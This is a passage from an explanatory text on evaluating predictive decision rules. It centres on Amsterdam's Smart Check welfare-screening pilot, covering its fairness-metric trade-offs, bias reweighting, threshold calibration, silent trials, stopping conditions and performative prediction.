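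In child protection, the error could go the other way. If a score led a team to send its last available investigator to one family, a family in the comparison group might have gone without a visit. Part of the measured benefit would then reflect that group's loss, and the benefit would shrink if every family had a score. A trial that randomised whole counties would avoid both problems, but it would need many counties to give a precise estimate.

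More data also can't determine the utilities. A larger trial in Utah would better estimate how many bail orders the advice prevents and how many arrests follow, but it couldn't establish how many bail orders are as bad as one arrest. People could answer that in a survey like Stevenson and Mayson's, which compared crime with days in jail. The court would then need to know how many days each bail order keeps someone in jail. The trial's measure of bail doesn't show that, because it records what the judge ordered and not whether the defendant could pay.

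## A staged pilot: Amsterdam's welfare screening model

An organisation can also introduce a rule in stages, starting where its mistakes can't hurt anyone and stopping if the results are bad. Amsterdam did this with Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city began designing it in 2019, used it on real applicants in 2023 and dropped it the same year. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code through a public records request. Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' data, so officials ran the journalists' tests themselves and sent back the totals.

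### What the city wanted

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and can pass it to an investigator, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from a city adviser in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted a model called Smart Check to screen applications instead of the caseworker. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of them, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than caseworkers. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that people who receive too much have to pay it back, and that the city cared more about keeping them out of debt than about catching as many fraudsters as possible. The city projected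 that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label that the city admitted was open to interpretation. The model used 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. It flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* describes a procedure in which one employee checked whether the flag was justified, a second investigated and a third made the decision, so a flag didn't by itself mean rejection.

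The city also consulted its Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. The developers removed age and several other variables in response to the council's objections, but in March 2022 the council told the city to stop altogether. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, too few to justify processing everyone's data this way, but the city went ahead.

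### A test without consequences

The developers first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no effect on the applicants. The table gives Lighthouse Reports' figures for this first model, where "wrongly flagged" means the application didn't warrant investigation.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Group worse off |
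|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who didn't warrant investigation (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |

On the first three measures, the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse. On the last measure, it treated Dutch applicants worse, because flags on them were more often wrong. This is the same conflict between fairness criteria as in the COMPAS dispute.

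The city chose to equalise the second measure because a needless investigation harms the person investigated, and it wanted each group to bear an equal share of that burden. It rejected the last measure because it saw it as being about the model's efficiency rather than its effect on vulnerable groups. The second measure is also more practical, since the city needs to know the outcome only for people it flags. To calculate a false positive rate, it would also have to know how many of the people it didn't flag had a sound application.

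The objection to the city's choice is that it can hide unequal risks for people who have done nothing wrong. The table implies that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants in the sample didn't warrant investigation. If the model wrongly flagged 16% of all applicants in each group, the city's measure would be equal for both groups. But a Dutch applicant who didn't warrant investigation would have a 30% chance of being flagged, and a non-Dutch one a 40% chance.

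This objection matters much less in live use, where most applications are sound. If 95% of applications from one group and 93% from the other were sound, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of each group's applications, the false positive rates would be 10.5% and 10.8%. The city's measure was therefore reasonable for the pilot but misleading for the test.

### Correcting the first model

The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which gave it a benchmark for the model. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, while the model was more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch nationals. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

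One possible explanation is that the caseworkers' bias produced the opposite bias in the model. Suppose there are 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, and 30 in each group have a faulty application. Caseworkers find all 60 by investigating 64 Dutch and 50 non-Dutch applicants. Among those investigated, 47% of the Dutch and 60% of the non-Dutch have a faulty application, so a model trained on records of these investigations would learn to treat characteristics common among non-Dutch applicants as signs of risk. Nobody has tested whether this happened in Amsterdam. Lighthouse Reports raised a different possibility, that staff had wrongly labelled more non-Dutch applicants as worth investigating.

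The developers responded by reweighting the training data. Suppose that 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants were labelled investigation-worthy. Counting each of those 40 people 1.25 times and each of those 60 people five-sixths of a time makes both totals 50. The other 60 Western applicants are then counted five-sixths of a time each, and the other 40 non-Western applicants 1.25 times each, so those totals are also 50. Nationality is now uncorrelated with the label in the weighted data, which makes the model less likely to penalise features associated with nationality.

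After the reweighting, Western and non-Western applicants in the test data had almost the same share of wrongful flags, and in the city's internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap on the table's last measure grew substantially, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. Better predictions can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports went too far in describing such trade-offs as unavoidable. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality might still leave the model unfair to, for example, women with a migration background.

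### The live pilot

From June to August 2023, the city ran the reweighted model on all incoming applications, nearly 1,600 in total, and now acted on its flags. (The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, dates the start of the pilot to April.) According to Lighthouse Reports, investigations increased, but the chance that one would find a problem hardly changed. The bias had also reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

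openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account, in which the final evaluation found that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts are partly compatible. Suppose caseworkers would investigate 70 of 1,000 applicants and be right about 28 of them, while the model flags 100 and is right about 40. Both are right 40% of the time. But if the model's scores are informative, the 70 applicants with the highest scores should include more than 28 faulty applications, so the model could be better than the caseworkers at ranking people and still do more harm. It is hard to see how the number of false positives could have fallen, though, since in this example it rises from 42 to 60.

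The city could not settle the matter because, as Lighthouse Reports explained, the model had fully replaced the old process and left nothing to compare it with. The Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed the same applications. The procedure in the Algorithm Register suggests that, in this review, enforcement staff checked the applications that the model had flagged. Such a check can find wrongful flags, but it doesn't show whom caseworkers would have chosen on their own.

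In early November 2023, de Zwart advised the city to end the project, because the model might automate unequal treatment and the city hadn't shown that it was useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project. The project manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted about 12 more months of testing. The city council backed the alderman's decision in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

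### Why the model flagged too many people

More than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of real applicants. As an illustration, suppose that this share was the only difference between the training data and the live applications, and that exactly half of the training cases were positive. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27. With even odds to begin with, the whole of that figure comes from the applicant's features. Among live applicants, the odds before looking at the features are 7 to 93, so

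odds = (7 / 93) × 1.27 = 0.096,

which is a probability of about 9%. If only 3% of applications were faulty, as the Participation Council's figure suggests, the probability would be about 4%.

By the threshold formula, investigating people with more than a 56% chance of a faulty application makes sense if a needless investigation is slightly worse than missing a faulty application. Investigating those with more than a 9% chance makes sense only if missing a faulty application is about ten times as bad as a needless investigation. The same cutoff therefore implied a very different judgement in live use, which conflicted with the city's wish to bother fewer people. The city would have needed a cutoff of about 0.93 to investigate only applicants who were more likely than not to have a faulty application.

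The test should have revealed this problem, but its sample seems to have been unusual. The table probably comes from the test, because its wrongful flags differ by about 30%, the same gap that Lighthouse Reports gave for the test. In the table, 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of the others were investigation-worthy, far more than in a normal month. Such a sample can be used to compare groups, but not to predict how many ordinary applicants will be flagged.

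### What a higher threshold would not explain

Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of investigations and probably made a larger share of them worthwhile. Its effect on the bias is less clear, because the gap between two groups can grow, shrink or reverse as the threshold moves.

The change in the share of faulty applications doesn't explain the reversal either. If nothing else had changed, people with sound applications would have been as likely to be flagged in the pilot as in the test. In the test, the reweighted model wrongly flagged the same percentage of all Dutch and all non-Dutch applicants. Since a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants had sound applications, those who did must have faced a higher risk of being flagged than their Dutch counterparts, as in the 30% and 40% example. The pilot should then have been harder on non-Dutch applicants, but it was harder on Dutch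 ones.

Chance could account for some of the result. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of all applicants. A 22% gap would then mean that 88 women and 72 men were wrongly flagged. A model equally likely to wrongly flag women and men would produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of all applicants, that probability would be about 5%. These results fit the city's verdict that the analysis was inconclusive better than the view that the pilot proved the model biased.

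The applicants with sound applications may also have differed between the training data and the pilot. Somebody had already found those in the training data suspicious, while most of those in the pilot would not have raised suspicion. A correction that works for the first group may overshoot for the second, and the public totals can't show whether it did. Lighthouse Reports also noted that the city couldn't fully reproduce its earlier results, including the original split between training and test data.

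### Running a better pilot

Medical researchers call the first stage a silent trial. *AI as an intervention* describes this as running a model in the background without influencing any decisions. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends silent trials because they expose a system to the cases it will meet in use, which past training data may not represent. Amsterdam could have run Smart Check silently on every new application for a month and counted the flags. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a project in Britain's National Health Service that used its silent stage partly to choose the system's settings.

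*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* lists useful checks for this stage, including calibration, performance in subgroups, missing data and how often the model is used on patients it wasn't built for. A welfare office could usefully add a random sample of unflagged applications for investigators to examine, since otherwise nobody learns what the model misses. *The silent trial* stresses the need for enough cases in a reasonable time, which is difficult when faulty applications are rare. If 3% are faulty, 1,600 applications contain about 48. There is little official help with these choices. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found no formal guidance on silent evaluation in healthcare.

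A silent trial can't show how staff and applicants will react to the flags, so the next stage is limited live use. Amsterdam could have run a small randomised trial, sending a random half of its applications to the model and the other half to caseworkers. With 800 applications in each half, caseworkers flagging 7% would pick 56 people. If the model picked 100, the city could be confident that the model was causing more investigations. But 800 in each half would be too few to be confident about a difference in quality, such as 40% of the caseworkers' flags being right and 50% of the model's. De Koning's extra year would have helped with that. If 1,600 applications arrive every three months, 6,400 arrive in a year, and with that many, the 22% gap between women and men in the earlier example would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

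The city also needed to decide in advance what would make it stop. The team knew that the project would end if it couldn't correct the bias, and it monitored bias and effectiveness during the pilot. But the alderman's stated reason for stopping was that the city couldn't be certain of preventing unintended discrimination, and no pilot can provide that certainty. A workable stopping condition includes a number and a comparison. For example, the city could have agreed to stop if the model flagged twice as many people as caseworkers did in the first 800 applications, or if the number of people it wrongly flagged in any group the city was tracking exceeded the caseworkers' number by a preset margin.

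Unless a model is compared with the process it would replace, the old process isn't held to the same standard. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". Berkers has a point about fairness, but the city still had a good reason to stop, because the pilot had not produced the fewer, better-aimed investigations the city had promised.

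### When people respond to the rule

A rule that passes its pilot still needs monitoring, partly because it can change the behaviour of the people it is applied to. If applicants learn that having several registered addresses makes an investigation more likely, some will tidy up their records and others will not apply. Researchers call this performative prediction, and *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) credits Perdomo and others with formalising it in 2020.

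Let D(θ) be the population that results from using model θ, and let L(θ′, D(θ)) be the average error of model θ′ on that population. A model θ is stable if, for every alternative θ′,

L(θ, D(θ)) ≤ L(θ′, D(θ)),

so nobody could improve on it using the data it gives rise to. It is optimal if, for every θ′,

L(θ, D(θ)) ≤ L(θ′, D(θ′)),

where each alternative faces the population that it would itself produce. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the organisation using a model usually wants the optimal one, but the stable one is easier to find and to certify, because the main methods only require retraining.

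Suppose people fill in their forms more carefully when they expect checks, so that the share of faulty applications is 12% minus half the share the model last predicted. A first model predicts 12%, and the share falls to 6%. The city retrains, the model predicts 6%, and the share rises to 9%. Further rounds give 7.5% and 8.25%, and the share eventually settles at 8%. But if the share is 12% minus the whole prediction, it swings between 0% and 12% forever, even though a prediction of 6% would have been stable. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that earlier work could generally guarantee that retraining settles down only if people respond weakly to the predictions and the error measure has a suitable shape (strongly convex). Otherwise, a single stable model may not exist or may be extremely hard to compute.

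A stable model can also be a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy, like the one that led doctors to withhold treatment. Suppose an office expects 10% of applicants to make mistakes on their forms, so it helps them, and 10% do. If it expects 50%, it treats them with suspicion and explains nothing, and 50% do. Both predictions are perfectly calibrated, so an office that monitored only calibration would not detect that the second has a larger average squared error (0.25 against 0.09) and is much worse for applicants. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can pass even very demanding calibration tests on the outcomes it shapes and still have the worst possible error.

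Deploying a model is a causal intervention, as *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) puts it, so the best way to monitor its effects is to keep some cases outside it. Having caseworkers handle a small group of applications without the model would help the city tell a change caused by the model from a change in the economy, although news of the model could influence those applicants too. Random checks matter even more if the city retrains the model, because without them the new version would learn mostly from people the old one selected for investigation. Nothing suggests that applicants' reactions caused Smart Check's problems, and a pilot of a few months was probably too short for many of them to react.

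### What has happened since

A city adviser told reporters in March 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The city has promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times. Gemeente Amsterdam's 2024 draft letter to the council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, announced a pilot in the city's enforcement work that would add random checks to those prompted by a specific signal, to see whether bias plays a role. The random checks would provide the comparison that Smart Check lacked, this time for the people the model was supposed to replace.

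Amsterdam still uses algorithms for people with low incomes. Since July 2025 it has used a tool to select qualifying requests for municipal tax relief, according to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*, and an employee makes the final decision. A mistake could still delay help, but the tool is used to find people to help rather than people to investigate. De Zwart had suggested going further, with an algorithm to find residents entitled to welfare who haven't applied.

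The Dutch national student finance agency used a simple risk profile from 2012 to 2023 to decide whose grants to check. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) reports that the profile contributed to indirect discrimination, and tests a way to look for such bias without data on people's demographic groups. Amsterdam's openness is still rare. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency based on five years of real decisions, reports that there is little evidence on how such systems behave in daily use.
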